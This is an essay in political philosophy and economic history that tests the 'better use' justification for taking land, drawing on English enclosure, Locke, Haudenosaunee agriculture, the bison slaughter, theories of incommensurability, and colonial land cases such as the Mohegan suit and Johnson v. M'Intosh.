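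Heldring and colleagues try to solve this problem by using differences in how strict parliamentary committees were. A parish's chance of getting an Act depended partly on which MPs would judge its Bill. For each parish, they calculate how often petitions succeeded among the 350 nearest parishes, excluding the parish itself, and use that figure to predict whether it would be enclosed. They then check whether parishes with better chances also had higher yields. Their sample has about 3,600 parishes, of which 1,163 were enclosed by Act, and the yields come from surveys that began in 1836.

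"The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures" finds that an enclosure Act raised wheat yields by 45 per cent and inequality in landholding by 22 points on the Gini scale. The scale runs from zero, when everyone owns the same amount of land, to 100, when one person owns it all. The average parish scored 74.

The 45 per cent figure applies to parishes where the committee's strictness could make a difference, and these had the most to gain. For parishes in general, Heldring and colleagues estimate an effect 75 to 78 per cent smaller, or a gain of roughly a tenth. They also compared rents on charity-owned plots before and after enclosure and found an increase of about 25 per cent. If land earns 30 per cent of national income, as one common method assumes, this rent increase implies that productivity rose by only about 7.5 per cent.

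Even these estimates are uncertain. The yield surveys were made to replace tithes with money payments, so they often omitted parishes where enclosure had already ended the tithe. Most of these gaps are in the Midlands, though Heldring and colleagues get similar results when they leave out the counties with the worst coverage. Their method also assumes that a region's success rate in Parliament affected its wheat yields only through enclosure. They test this assumption in several ways, but neighbouring parishes share soil and markets as well as MPs, so the success rate could still be related to yields for other reasons.

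Using figures Young himself collected between 1768 and 1770, Allen had found open and enclosed farms about equally efficient after allowing for soil, climate and common rights. His sample has 231 farms, of which 159 were enclosed, 27 open and 45 partly open. The open farms grew slightly more wheat, 24.5 bushels an acre against 22.5 on the enclosed farms, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

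Open and enclosed farms differed in who received the profits. After paying rent, taxes and all other costs, a farmer on open land kept about £1.22 an acre, while one on enclosed land kept £0.24. Nearly every enclosure Act cancelled existing leases, so landlords could charge what the land was worth. Rents could therefore rise steeply even if output did not, and Allen concluded that enclosure mainly moved income from farmers to landowners who were already rich. In later work he put the gain in wheat yields at 1.9 per cent, and in his 1992 book he credited small open-field farmers with a considerable part of England's growth in agricultural productivity since the Middle Ages.

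Allen's data also have limits. Young arranged much of one tour with landlords he met at the York races. The farms he surveyed were on land light enough for turnips, so they provide little evidence about heavy clays or permanent pasture, where enclosure may have helped more. Allen also compared open and enclosed farms as he found them, which Heldring and colleagues think hides much of the gain.

More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Beyond enclosure*, Wilson (2025) studied the Corbet family's estates in Shropshire from 1740 to 1840 and found great changes in farming but little sign that they raised productivity. She attributes the changes largely to how the indebted family managed its land. One family's estates cannot overturn a national result, but they suggest that enclosure did not improve every farm. Together, the studies suggest a modest average gain and a large one in some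 parishes, so the improvers were partly right.

### What the commoners lost

Open-field villages were unequal. Kumon (2021), in *Wealth Inequality in Pre-industrial Rural England*, used enclosure records to estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of villagers typically owned no land. But many of the landless had some use of the commons, which a measure of land ownership does not include.

*Decline and disappearance*, a chapter of Neeson's *Commoners* (1993), examines small landholders in Northamptonshire. According to History of Public Space's *Neeson's commoners* (2019), she used land tax records to show that at enclosure many holdings changed hands, the original ones shrank sharply, and the number of small owners and tenants fell. *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, the thesis behind the book, found that in many parishes two thirds of commoners sold some or all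 of their land or gave up rented holdings. Only half as many did so in nearby open parishes over the same period, so a general decline in small farming cannot explain all of the losses. The Cato Institute (2023) reports that the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in enclosed Northamptonshire parishes and did not change in unenclosed ones.

The effect on small owners varied by county. In Buckinghamshire, the historian Michael Turner found that many small owners sold up and other small owners replaced them. A count of small farms there might therefore show little change, even though many of the original families had gone. In Warwickshire, J. M. Martin found both turnover and an overall decline in small owners, and child mortality also rose.

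People who owned nothing are harder to trace, and many of them were women. Humphries argues that women and children did most of the work on the commons, gathering fuel and food and looking after animals. She valued what families collected at the market price of similar goods and concluded that common rights mattered a good deal, although other historians had considered them almost worthless because they brought in little cash. When the commons closed, families became more dependent on wages and on whoever could earn them.

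A cow was the most valuable thing many labourers owned. *'The Bull Is Half the Herd'* (Tan, 2002) reports estimates that one could be worth up to half a man's yearly wage. But a cow gives no milk until she has had a calf, and a family with one cow could not afford a bull. In open-field villages, certain landowners had to provide a bull for everyone. In 1740 one village fined Robert Ekins 13 shillings and fourpence for failing to put a bull and a boar on the common. After enclosure, small owners had trouble finding a bull, and many gave up their cows even if they had grass to feed them. At Baldon in Oxfordshire, Young met cottagers who still had their two to four acres but no longer kept cows. Tan calculates that even commoners who received some land usually ended up worse off.

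Some improvers welcomed this result. J. Plymley, who surveyed farming in Shropshire, complained that the commons gave labourers "a sort of independence". A man with a cow worked fewer days for wages, and his daughter stayed at home to milk it when she could have been "a useful servant".

### Why true gains do not settle the matter

Suppose that Heldring and colleagues are right and that a parish's wheat yields rose by nearly half. Suppose also that a widow there had cut gorse on the marsh for thirty years, and the commissioners gave her nothing because she could not prove a legal right. Telling her that a farmer now grows more wheat there would not answer her complaint. The claim about output is true in this case, so if she was wronged, the better-use argument must have some other fault, either in who applied it and how, or in its principle.

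This inference depends on accepting that she was wronged. Someone who judges farming policy only by total output could say she was unlucky and the country was right to enclose the marsh. But few of enclosure's defenders judged it by output alone. Parliament required compensation for legal rights, which makes little sense if higher yields were enough to entitle the enclosers to the land. Young, who believed in the higher yields more than almost anyone, still thought the poor deserved plots.

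His proposal suggests a less radical explanation, that enclosure was wrong only because it compensated people badly. J. L. and Barbara Hammond come close to this view in *The Village Labourer*. They argue that enclosures "as they were carried out" sacrificed the poor needlessly, because Parliament ignored proposals by Young and others that would have helped them. Humphries cites calculations by the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann suggesting that slower enclosure would not have reduced Britain's growth very much.

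The compensation reply is strongest if the improvers were right about yields. If output rose by 45 per cent, the owners could have paid every commoner in full and still profited, so not paying was a choice. If Allen is right, there was almost nothing to pay with, because the landowners' gain was mostly other people's loss. Many landowners would then not have enclosed if they had been obliged to compensate for that loss.

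Full compensation would also have required more than a grant of land. The cottagers of Baldon had lost a village institution that made their land useful, and no individual allotment could replace it. The independence Plymley described would have been even harder to make up for, because an encloser who wanted labourers to depend on wages could not give them an equivalent freedom without defeating part of his own purpose.

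But these problems concern the size and form of the payment, and they do not show that a fully compensated taking would be wrong. An anonymous letter to the Bishop of Lincoln in 1796, quoted by Neeson, comes closer to an objection of principle. The writer compares enclosure to the biblical story of King Ahab, who wanted Naboth's vineyard, notes that Ahab meant to pay "a proper recompence", and condemns taking a poor man's land "contrary to his inclination". On this view Naboth could refuse a fair price simply because the vineyard was his. Yet the writer also complains that what the poor received was "by no means a compensation", so we cannot tell whether either complaint would have remained if the other had been met. Many people today accept that a government may buy a house against its owner's will to build a railway, and they would probably accept the same for a pasture if the need were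 great enough and the price fair. The history of enclosure cannot show whether they or Naboth are right, because the small commoners who were overruled had usually been underpaid as well.

### How far the comparison with colonies goes

Imogen Tyler (2025), in *Enclosures and the Making of Modern Britain*, asks why scholars have studied English enclosure separately from Britain's seizure of land overseas, and argues that the two were entangled. Both involved the same vocabulary of waste and improvement, and in both, customary use counted for little without a title that an English lawyer would recognise.

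In England, however, both sides lived under the same law, and the enclosers usually owned much of the land already. They were ending an arrangement they shared with the commoners, whereas the settlers of Massachusetts came from overseas. Commoners could also object in a forum with some power to stop the enclosers. In Northamptonshire, opponents petitioned or spoke against a majority of the Bills that eventually passed, and others tore down fences. At West Haddon, a riot began as a supposed football match. The commoners had weak formal protections, since fewer than one person in ten could vote for Parliament, but the Indians of New England had no vote in the government that granted away their land.

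Enclosure did not deprive a separate people of self-government either. Villagers lost much of their local control, because their juries and field meetings had little left to regulate once the common was gone, but Parliament ruled them both before and after. English enclosure therefore cannot explain what is wrong with imposing foreign rule, which is what Ypi, Stilz and Renzo try to identify. It bears more directly on Moore's question about the taking of territory, since it suggests that people can be seriously wronged by losing land even if they keep their country.

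Ypi could answer that the real injustice was that the commoners, too, had no equal part in setting the terms they lived under. That describes the procedure fairly, since it counted owners by the value of their land. But even if everyone in the village had had an equal vote, a small majority might still have decided to fence off the marsh and give the widow nothing.

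## Whether "better use" means anything apart from a chosen standard

Historians of enclosure mostly measure its success in bushels of wheat per acre. That measure is reasonable in a parish where everyone grows grain and eats bread, but it is much less obviously suited to comparing a wheat field with a hunting range, because farmers and hunters want different things from land. The colonizers' first two premises, that the holders used the land poorly and that the taker would use it better, both depend on some measure of good use. If every measure is arbitrary, archaeology could not show whether those premises are true.

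### What Locke counted

In §43 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke compares two acres of equal natural fertility. The English acre bears twenty bushels of wheat, and he puts its yearly benefit to mankind at £5. He thinks the benefit of the uncultivated American acre is possibly "not worth a Penny", and certainly less than a thousandth of the English figure, if everything an Indian got from it were "valued, and sold here".

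By "here" he meant England. A hunter eats or wears most of what he takes from a forest, and his venison would have rotted before it reached a London market. A forest can therefore keep a village alive and still be worth almost nothing by this test. Local prices would have given a different result. In the 1650s the Dutch colonist Adriaen van der Donck wrote that his countrymen on the Hudson bought corn and beans from their Native neighbours by the boatload.

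Locke had another standard available in §37, where he writes that before people agreed to value gold, the worth of things depended only on "their usefulness to the Life of Man". His ratios grow as he moves away from this standard. He rates the English acre ten times better when he counts provisions, a hundred times when he counts "conveniencies of life", and a thousand times when he counts money.

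He also counts what the English acre produces without subtracting the labour that goes into it. To show that labour creates nearly all the value of a loaf, he lists the ploughman, the reaper, the thresher and the baker, then the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber. Anyone working out how much better off the English were would have to subtract all of that labour.

### Maize against wheat

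The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, grew maize, beans and squash together on small mounds in what is now New York, a system known as the Three Sisters. In *The Paradox of Plows and Productivity*, the agronomist Jane Mt.Pleasant concludes that in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries Haudenosaunee farmers harvested three to five times as much grain per acre as wheat farmers in Europe. One reason is that maize can yield more than wheat. The other is that the Haudenosaunee did not plough, and ploughing breaks down the organic matter that feeds a crop.

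In *Food Yields and Nutrient Analyses of the Three Sisters*, Mt.Pleasant (2016) also calculated that a hectare of the Three Sisters produced 12.25 million kilocalories and 349 kilograms of protein. The table below converts her figures to acres and compares them with Locke's twenty bushels of wheat, assuming his wheat resembled modern wheat (about 3,300 kilocalories and 110 grams of protein per kilogram). It also includes a far lower estimate of maize yields before European contact, from Schroeder (1999), in *Maize Productivity in the Eastern Woodlands and Great Plains of North America*.

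| One acre | Grain (bushels) | Energy (million kcal) | Protein (kg) | Adults fed for a year, by energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sisters (Mt.Pleasant) | 47 | 5.0 | 141 | 5.4 |
| Maize alone (Schroeder) | 10 | 0.9 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Wheat (Locke) | 20 | 1.8 | 60 | 2.0 |

Mt.Pleasant's figures put the Haudenosaunee acre ahead on every measure. The protein total slightly overstates its food value, because maize is short of two essential amino acids that beans supply. The ideal mixture is about 30 per cent beans, but her Three Sisters fields produced only 74 kilograms of beans per hectare against nearly three tonnes of maize. Haudenosaunee farmers could make up some of the difference by planting beans separately. They also cooked maize in an alkaline solution, which improves its protein.

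With Schroeder's figures, wheat comes out ahead on every measure, so even someone who has already chosen a standard needs to know which corn yield is right. Schroeder used nineteenth-century records of Native farmers, who averaged about 19 bushels an acre without ploughs, and she allowed for grain lost before it was eaten. But by then the Haudenosaunee had lost most of their best land, so later records probably understate what they had grown on it. Mt.Pleasant used field trials from the 1990s. Generations of ploughing had worn out the soil there, and the experimenters added fertilizer to imitate its earlier condition, which involved some guesswork. Her higher figure fits the reports of the American soldiers who burned Haudenosaunee fields in 1779. One called the crop "the best corn I ever saw", though nobody measured the yield. Her estimate seems safer for good Haudenosaunee land than for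 eastern North America as a whole.

The ranking probably changes when the measure is labour. Haudenosaunee women planted and weeded by hand. Growing three crops together took less time than growing them separately, but a plough team can work far more land than a woman with a hoe. Schroeder found that gardens worked without ploughs averaged 0.59 acres per family. Even at Mt.Pleasant's yields, that is about 28 bushels of maize, while an English farmer with ten acres of Locke's wheat would have harvested 200 bushels. The true gap is smaller, because oxen need pasture and care, and the smiths and woodcutters on Locke's list also worked for that harvest. A family with half an acre of maize also had time to hunt, fish and trade. None of these studies measures hours worked, so it is hard to say how much more food an hour of work produced with a plough.

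Growing maize without a plough does even better when judged by how well it keeps the soil fertile. After the United States removed the Haudenosaunee from their lands at the end of the eighteenth century, American farmers ploughed the land, and within fifty years maize yields in five counties of western New York had fallen below 30 bushels an acre. Scholars used to think that the Haudenosaunee moved their villages every 20 to 40 years because they too had exhausted their fields. Archaeology's *Maize Maintenance* (2024) describes a study by John Hart and Susan Winchell-Sweeney that casts doubt on this view. They analysed nitrogen isotopes in maize kernels from three villages that predate European contact.

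But yields in western New York recovered once farmers adopted practices that offset the damage from ploughing. The plough looks like bad husbandry over fifty years but may not over a hundred and fifty, so anyone who ranks the two systems by their effect on soil must decide how many years to count. The New York evidence also concerns ploughed maize, so it counts against the plough but is of little use for judging wheat.

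### Tall people on unploughed land

All these measures except labour are about what an acre produces. The peoples of the Great Plains would score badly on any of them, because they lived largely by hunting bison over enormous ranges. Yet they were among the tallest people in the world, and height is a good sign of how well people ate as children. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2022) cites evidence that these societies lived as well as Europeans of the time, or better.

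In the late nineteenth century the number of bison fell from about 8 million to fewer than 500. In some regions the herds disappeared in little more than ten years, after tanners in England and Germany learned in 1871 to make commercial leather from the hides. Feir and colleagues studied the heights of more than 15,000 Native Americans, which the anthropologist Franz Boas collected between 1889 and 1903. They compared people born before and after the slaughter, then compared that change with the change over the same generations in nations that had never relied on bison. The nations that had relied on bison lost 2.5 centimetres in height relative to the others, which eliminated their earlier height advantage.

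In the early 1900s, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in bison nations than in nations that had never relied on the animal. In the published version of the study, Feir and colleagues also find that people in bison nations were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation. Their income per person is still 28 per cent lower today. The gap is smaller for nations that had banks nearby when the herds collapsed, because credit helped people move or take up other work.

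These figures measure how losing the herds affected the people who depended on them. They leave out what settlers gained from farming the plains, so they cannot show that hunting was the better use overall. They do show how poorly a market price can track welfare. By Locke's test, bison were worth very little while Plains peoples were eating them and became valuable just as those peoples began to starve. By one estimate, traders shipped a million bison hides from the United States to France and England in 1875 alone.

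Better data on welfare would not settle the whole dispute. Wheat farms can support many more people on the same land than bison hunting can. Vattel cared about how many people the earth could feed, whereas height is evidence of how well each person lived. Someone could prefer a large population in fair health to a small one in excellent health without being wrong about any fact.

### Different ideas of what land is

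In *Latin America in Theories of Territorial Rights*, Kolers (2017) thinks the disagreement starts before anyone chooses a measure, because peoples differ about what land is. He calls a people's shared conception of land its *ethnogeography*. In the Anglo-American ethnogeography, land is either a resource or waste.

The Nukak, a nomadic people of the Colombian Amazon, live by a different standard of good use. When they leave a camp, their food waste rots into the ground and edible plants grow there, so old camps become what the researcher Gustavo Politis calls "wild orchards". An outsider might want such a spot for its richness without realizing that the Nukak had created it. Kolers adds that a Nukak visitor to an industrial city would find nothing to eat and nowhere to sleep, and could fairly call it a wasteland.

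He argues that this is a problem for anyone who bases title on efficient use, even philosophers who have relaxed Locke's test to include nomads. If the Nukak way of life counts as waste, others may take the forest and end that way of life. If the test is loose enough for the Nukak to pass, almost everyone passes, including a company that contaminates the soil with uranium tailings.

Kolers would replace efficiency with *plenitude*, or fullness. A people fills a place by knowing it closely and organizing it for its own purposes, and it must be able to keep this up forever. Each people decides for itself what a full place looks like, but outsiders can check whether it has succeeded, for example by asking whether its members know what grows there and can find their way around.

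Plenitude suits the Nukak, but it is still a common standard that demands permanence of everyone, including peoples who may not think in such terms. The farmers who wore out western New York would have failed it for decades. It also does not always help the dispossessed. Kolers holds that people whose forest has since been logged and ploughed are not entitled to that land, only to some place where they can live as they now wish. He would often compensate them, and he counts it against a colonial power that it emptied the place. Even so, settlers' grandchildren who farmed the land with care might have a better claim to it than the grandchildren of the people the settlers drove out.

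Kolers goes further, writing that, at least within limits, "the best use is determined by who has a right ...". Whether a garden should grow roses or potatoes depends mostly on what the gardener wants, so we need to know whose garden it is before we can say which is better. The better-use argument reverses this order by using the best use of land to determine whose it is.

### Goods that are hard to rank

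Even one person with a single idea of what land is for may be unable to rank two uses of it. Philosophers call things *incommensurable* when they "lack a common measure" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and it does not seem to.

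Two uses of land can pass the same test. Suppose a people cannot say whether a valley is better as a hunting ground or as wheat fields, and then someone finds a way to grow one more bushel an acre. The fields are now better than they were, but the extra bushel hardly settles the choice, as it would have if the two uses had been equally good.

Ruth Chang thinks that such options can still be compared. They may be *on a par*, which she treats as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, she imagines a line of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart can be compared with the last sculptor, and she thinks one small step cannot make comparison impossible, so he can be compared with Michelangelo too. Likewise, good wheat fields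 are plainly a better use of a valley than a hunting ground with almost no game left. If Chang is right, the wheat fields must also be comparable with a hunting ground full of deer, even if neither is better.

Other philosophers see only the ordinary difficulty of applying words here. John Broome thinks "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so some pairs of options are borderline cases. Others think one option is better but we cannot tell which.

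None of these views helps a taker much, because he has to show that his use of the valley is *better*. A people deciding what to do with its own valley can reasonably choose any use that is not worse than the alternatives, a rule that the economist Amartya Sen defended. But if "not worse" were enough to justify taking the valley, the hunters could take it back by the same argument. On Broome's view it is not true that the taker's use is better, and if the answer is unknowable, the taker cannot know that his use is better.

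Raz also argued that people show what some things mean to them by refusing to price them. Most people would be insulted by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being capable of it, not a judgment that companionship is worth more than any sum. In his view, someone who accepts the offer is not irrational but has chosen a different kind of life. A people that will not name a price for a burial ground may be doing the same as those who refuse the offer. Chang objects that, on this account, whether two things are incommensurable depends on which social conventions a person has joined. But neither the settlers nor the holders had joined the other's convention, so the settlers' price for the burial ground has no special authority.

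### What is bad on almost any view

Not every ranking of land uses is a matter of taste, because hunger, early death and the death of children are bad by nearly everyone's standards. A Nukak mother and a Devonshire ploughman would have disagreed about what a forest is for, but both would have thought it bad for a child to starve there. Even Kolers accepts this. In *Land, Conflict, and Justice* he writes that "everyone's stomach must be filled somehow", and that a theory of territory that ignored this would be perverse.

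This objection applies to more than hunger. Chang's argument suggests that very different goods can be ranked if the gap between them is wide enough. If a new use of a valley would save hundreds of children but mean that its people lost one minor festival, hardly anyone would call the two uses incomparable. A defender of the better-use argument can therefore reject Locke's use of prices and still hold that some uses of land are better than others.

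A partial ranking can allow for this. One use of land counts as better than another if it does at least as well by every standard that the people affected seriously hold, and clearly better by at least one. If the standards conflict, it may still count as better when the gain is enormous and the loss trivial. Otherwise the two uses stay unranked. Someone must still decide which standards people seriously hold, but that leaves much less room for choice than letting whoever takes the land pick a single standard.

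Under this rule, Haudenosaunee maize and European wheat probably stay unranked, since maize does better on food and soil, at least on good land, while wheat does better on labour. Bison hunting and wheat farming also stay unranked, because hunting supported healthier people but farming supports more people. The hide trade is the clearest case in the evidence, and it goes against the takers. The trade left Plains peoples shorter and poorer, more of their children died, and within a few years hardly any bison were left to hunt. The benefit was that hide hunters, tanners and traders made money for about a decade.

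A principle that gave land to its better user would therefore not settle many of the cases colonizers argued about, but it could settle some, even in a taker's favour. Suppose a people lost children to hunger every winter in a valley where wheat would grow well. Farming the valley would then be better by their own standards, provided that they got to eat the wheat. Higher yields would not guarantee that, since English enclosure raised yields in some parishes while labourers' families lost their milk. But if the people did get to eat the wheat, a critic could not dismiss the taker's claim by saying that all standards are relative.

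But if wheat really would be better by the holders' own standards, they have a reason to grow it themselves. The taker still has to explain why the land should change hands. The English at Plymouth learned to plant maize from Indians who were better at it, and nobody proposed that the Indians' greater skill entitled them to the colony's land.

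## Who decides: judging in one's own cause

Even if wheat would serve a hungry people better by their own standards, somebody has to establish that it would. The fourth premise of the better-use argument allows the taker to do this himself. Under the Massachusetts law of 1633, for example, the colony decided what counted as improving Indian land, and its own settlers stood to gain any land that failed the test. Some critics think that letting the taker judge is enough to defeat the argument, whether or not wheat would be better, and they can quote Locke in support.

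In §13 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke considers an objection to his "strange doctrine" that where there is no government, everyone may enforce the law of nature. The objection is that it is unreasonable for people to judge their own cases, because self-love will make them partial to themselves and their friends. Locke agrees and calls civil government the proper remedy. He adds that absolute monarchy is no remedy, since the monarch also judges his own case.

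But Locke does not forbid people to judge their own cases when they have no common judge, though he warns that they will do it badly. In §38 he says that if a man lets the grass or fruit on his enclosed land rot, the land counts as waste and anyone else may take it. He does not say who decides whether this has happened. A colonist could therefore answer that he and the Indians had no common judge, so he was free to act on his own opinion.

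### Three objections to self-judging

A critic who quotes §13 may have any of three objections in mind, and a neutral judge would not answer all of them.

The *reliability objection* is that people who want something are bad at judging whether they should have it. When John Cotton called the Indians' burning of the woods a pastime, he was defending his own colony's title, so his opinion is poor evidence that they had made no real use of the land. But a biased person can still be right. A judge with nothing to gain would remove this objection, and a good enough survey of the land might too.

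The *public-rule objection* is about what happens when everyone knows they may act on such opinions. Suppose a hundred groups of settlers sincerely conclude that they would use their neighbours' land better, and only twenty are right. A rule that lets each group act on its own conclusion permits eighty bad seizures for the sake of twenty good ones. Limiting the rule to groups that are right would not help, because the other eighty think they are right too. Requiring a neutral judge would solve this problem, as long as the takers could not choose, pay or ignore him.

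According to the *standing objection*, the taker may be right, but he has no authority to settle the matter for his equals. Locke again supplies the premise, writing in §9 that the lawmakers of England, France or Holland are to an Indian "men without authority". Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that even a perfectly fit man may not judge his own dispute, because fairness would then require letting the other party judge it too. Kant's view that no one's will alone can bind others supports the same conclusion.

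A judge's neutrality does not answer the objection that he lacks standing to decide. A Swiss professor with no stake in America might study a valley for a year and correctly conclude that settlers would farm it better than the hunters who live there, but he would have no more authority over the hunters than the settlers had. A judge has standing only if both sides have accepted him or if he belongs to a legal order in which both have an equal part.

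### The Mohegans against Connecticut

The Mohegan people, allies of the English in Connecticut, spent about seventy years in a lawsuit against the colony. In 1640 their sachem (leader), Uncas, made an agreement with the colony over a large part of his territory. According to Dartmouth's *Mason Land Case*, it is unclear whether he gave the land away or only entrusted it. Conroy (1994), in *The Defense of Indian Land Rights*, shows that the colony nevertheless went on recognising Mohegan ownership for decades. In 1671 Major John Mason, acting as go-between, reserved a tract of eight miles by four for the tribe for ever.

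Connecticut made formal agreements with Uncas while he could field warriors. It had less to fear after he died in about 1683, and in the 1690s it began to grant Mohegan land to its own people, including a 1698 grant to the colony's governor. In 1703 it attached the reserved tract to the town of New London. Mason's heirs, who had lost their own say over the land, sued in the tribe's name. They asked for a royal commission because a Connecticut court would have been ruling on Connecticut's own grants.

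Joseph Dudley, the governor of Massachusetts, was one of the commissioners who heard the case in 1705. Connecticut governed itself under a royal charter, and Dudley and his allies wanted the Crown to take it over. The commissioners found for the Mohegans, and in Conroy's view they paid little or no attention to the evidence. Connecticut refused to recognise the commission and lobbied against it in London, and nobody ever carried out the judgment.

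In the 1730s Mason's grandson sailed to London with Mahomet, a Mohegan who claimed to be the rightful sachem. They persuaded the Privy Council, which heard appeals from the colonies, to appoint a second commission, though both men died before it met. Rhode Island's governor and assistants dominated the commission. In 1738 they refused to let anyone read out the 1705 judgment, and the Mohegans' lawyers walked out. The Privy Council set aside this commission's decision as well.

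The third commission, in 1743, was the first to give both sides a hearing. Five New Yorkers sat on it, and two councillors from New Jersey joined them later. William Smith spoke first, for Connecticut, and argued that the colony had owned the land since 1640 and that its later acknowledgements of Mohegan title were acts of kindness. He finished with the better-use argument that five or six hundred families had settled and improved the land, and that evicting them would turn it "once again into wilderness".

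William Bollan, arguing for the Mohegans, studied a copy of Smith's remarks for several days and answered them point by point. He said that Connecticut's side had written all the treaties in English, which the Mohegans could not read, and asked the judges to give the Mohegans the benefit of any doubt. He also said the Mohegans had kept back enough land for hunting as well as planting because they could not continue as a people without it.

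A majority found for Connecticut, holding that the colony could acknowledge Uncas's boundaries in a treaty without weakening its own earlier title, especially since the treaty was with Indians, "a barbarous people, not then subject to the regular course of law". Connecticut could therefore rely on the documents in which the Mohegans gave up land and disregard those in which it had recognised Mohegan land. One judge, Daniel Horsmanden, considered the Mohegans a separate people and thought the case belonged under a "law equal to both parties", the law of nature and nations, but he signed the final judgment. The Masons appealed, and in 1773 the Privy Council decided for Connecticut.

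In 1705 and 1738 the result depended on who the judges were, as one would expect from the reliability objection. The only judges who ever ruled for the Mohegans were hostile to Connecticut, though that does not show that they ruled wrongly. The 1743 decision should worry anyone who puts much hope in neutral judges. The judges in that case had no obvious stake in Connecticut's land, but they still applied the taker's standard, reading a treaty differently because one side was Indian. Financial interest does not predict their votes very well, since Horsmanden, who came closest to Bollan's view of the law, was heavily involved in schemes for tribal land in New York.

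The case also supports the public-rule objection. Sending the dispute to a royal commission did not keep interested people out of it, because they fought over who would appoint the commissioners. Even the Mohegans' champions, the Masons, were willing to drop the suit for money. Before the 1743 hearing, Connecticut offered them £3,000 in colonial paper money to do so, some of it for the tribe. The Masons asked for about twice as much and formal recognition as the tribe's guardians, or for £20,000 if the colony could not remove a tenant from Mohegan land. Conroy reports that the talks failed because Connecticut thought the price too high.

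The commissions had a somewhat better claim to judge the case than Connecticut's own assembly, because Mohegans who supported the suit had looked to the Crown for justice. But the tribe was divided. Ben Uncas, the sachem whom the colony recognised, signed a release of all the tribe's claims, and a majority of the tribe then renounced him in favour of a rival. The Crown was also involved in the dispute, since it had issued the charter under which Connecticut claimed the land.

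In 1764 Samson Occom, a Mohegan minister who had attended the 1743 hearings, wrote to the Crown's superintendent of Indian affairs to complain that colonial overseers had interfered in the succession of sachems. In the letter, quoted in Early Indigenous Literatures' *Occom’s Metaphors of Territorial Belonging & Sovereignty*, he accused the colony of using "arbitrary power over us" and asked where it had got that power. Even a fair judge would not have removed the other disadvantage Occom saw. He doubted that Indians would ever stand a good chance against the English in land disputes because, as New England Diary's *Cheated again* quotes him, the English had all the money and learning.

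None of these courts had to decide whether better use gives title to land. The lawyers argued mainly about deeds, treaties and the charter. But Smith evidently thought that five hundred improved farms would influence the judges, and he was probably right.

### A suit with no Indigenous party

The Mohegans had a lawyer, though he probably took his instructions from the Masons. The Piankeshaw people had nobody to represent them in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the 1823 U.S. Supreme Court case that became the foundation of American law on Indigenous land. Thomas Johnson, a former justice of that court, had bought land from the Piankeshaw. His heirs' tenants sued William M'Intosh, who held a grant from the federal government. The suit was collusive, meaning that land speculators had arranged an artificial dispute to get the ruling they wanted.

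Johnson's side needed the Indians to have been full owners, since otherwise they had nothing to sell, so the statement of facts described the Indian nations as "absolute owners and proprietors of the soil". As in Connecticut, the case for Indigenous ownership came from people who hoped to profit by it. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled against them. According to the legal publisher Justia, he held that a conquered people may go on living on its land but cannot transfer title to it, so private purchases from Indians are void.

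Marshall declined to say whether farmers have a right "on abstract principles" to expel hunters. In a passage that Lehigh University's *Supreme Court* timeline quotes, he explained that conquest "gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny", whatever anyone privately thinks of its justice. This was candid and also convenient for the government that employed him, which had granted M'Intosh his land and was now the only lawful buyer of what the Indians still held. Yet Marshall still used the better-use argument later in the opinion. He wrote that the Europeans' principles might find "some excuse, if not justification" in the Indians' character and habits, and that to leave them in possession was to leave the country a wilderness, a word Smith had used eighty years earlier.

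The ruling bound both parties, who were subject to American law and had chosen to go to court. It is much less clear why it should have bound the Piankeshaw. They could not have won, because they were not a party to the case and Marshall had held that the court could not consider whether the conquest was just. The 1705 commission was badly biased, but it could at least rule that the colony had to return the land.

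### When nobody is impartial

Marshall could have argued that no American judge was neutral about the title to America. Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity* that a legal doctrine lets judges hear a case in which nearly every available judge has the same disqualifying interest, because otherwise nobody could hear it. This doctrine is an exception to the old maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that nobody should be judge in his own cause. Orth (2023) gives the orthodox view of the maxim, citing a version in the great compilation of Roman law and a modern authority who calls the right to an impartial judge "self-evident".

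In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls the maxim that no one should judge their own cause a "misleading half-truth" because it has too many exceptions. American legislators set their own salaries and often draw their own districts. Judges decide lawsuits about judges' pay, and many government agencies write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and then try the cases.

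Some of this self-judging is unavoidable. If the Supreme Court does not have the last word on the limits of its own power, some other body does, and that body will be ruling on its own power. In other cases an impartial judge is available, but using one would sacrifice too much expertise, independence or speed. Vermeule concludes that anyone who objects that an institution judges its own cause must also ask whether the conflict could be avoided, and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

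This defeats the quickest refutation of premise 4. A colonizer can say that one side had to decide, because no impartial judge stood between him and the Indians, and that his side knew more about farming. The maxim alone is not enough to answer him. Vermeule's own reasoning helps answer him, though, because he asks what other protections exist when an interested party decides. Legislators who vote themselves too much money have to face the voters. Congress could still remove a president who pardoned himself. The Mohegans could not vote out Connecticut's assembly, and their main protection against it had been Uncas's warriors.

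Vermeule's best examples also come from inside a legal system, which has to produce a final answer and already has some authority over the people it binds. Two peoples who meet for the first time can bargain instead. Each then judges in its own cause, but neither binds the other, because nothing changes hands until both agree. If they fail to agree, the newcomers go without the land, which is a real loss but seldom an emergency. Locke wrote in §14 that a bargain between a Swiss and an Indian in the woods of America binds them both, though neither has a government over him. A colonizer who says somebody had to decide must explain why he could not have made an offer and accepted a refusal.

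### The holders judge their own cause too

But a people that turns newcomers away is also making a judgment. It has decided that it needs all its land, or that its own use of the land is good enough, and it gains by deciding so. Vattel complained that hunting peoples held far more land than they needed, and hunters are no more neutral on that question than settlers are.

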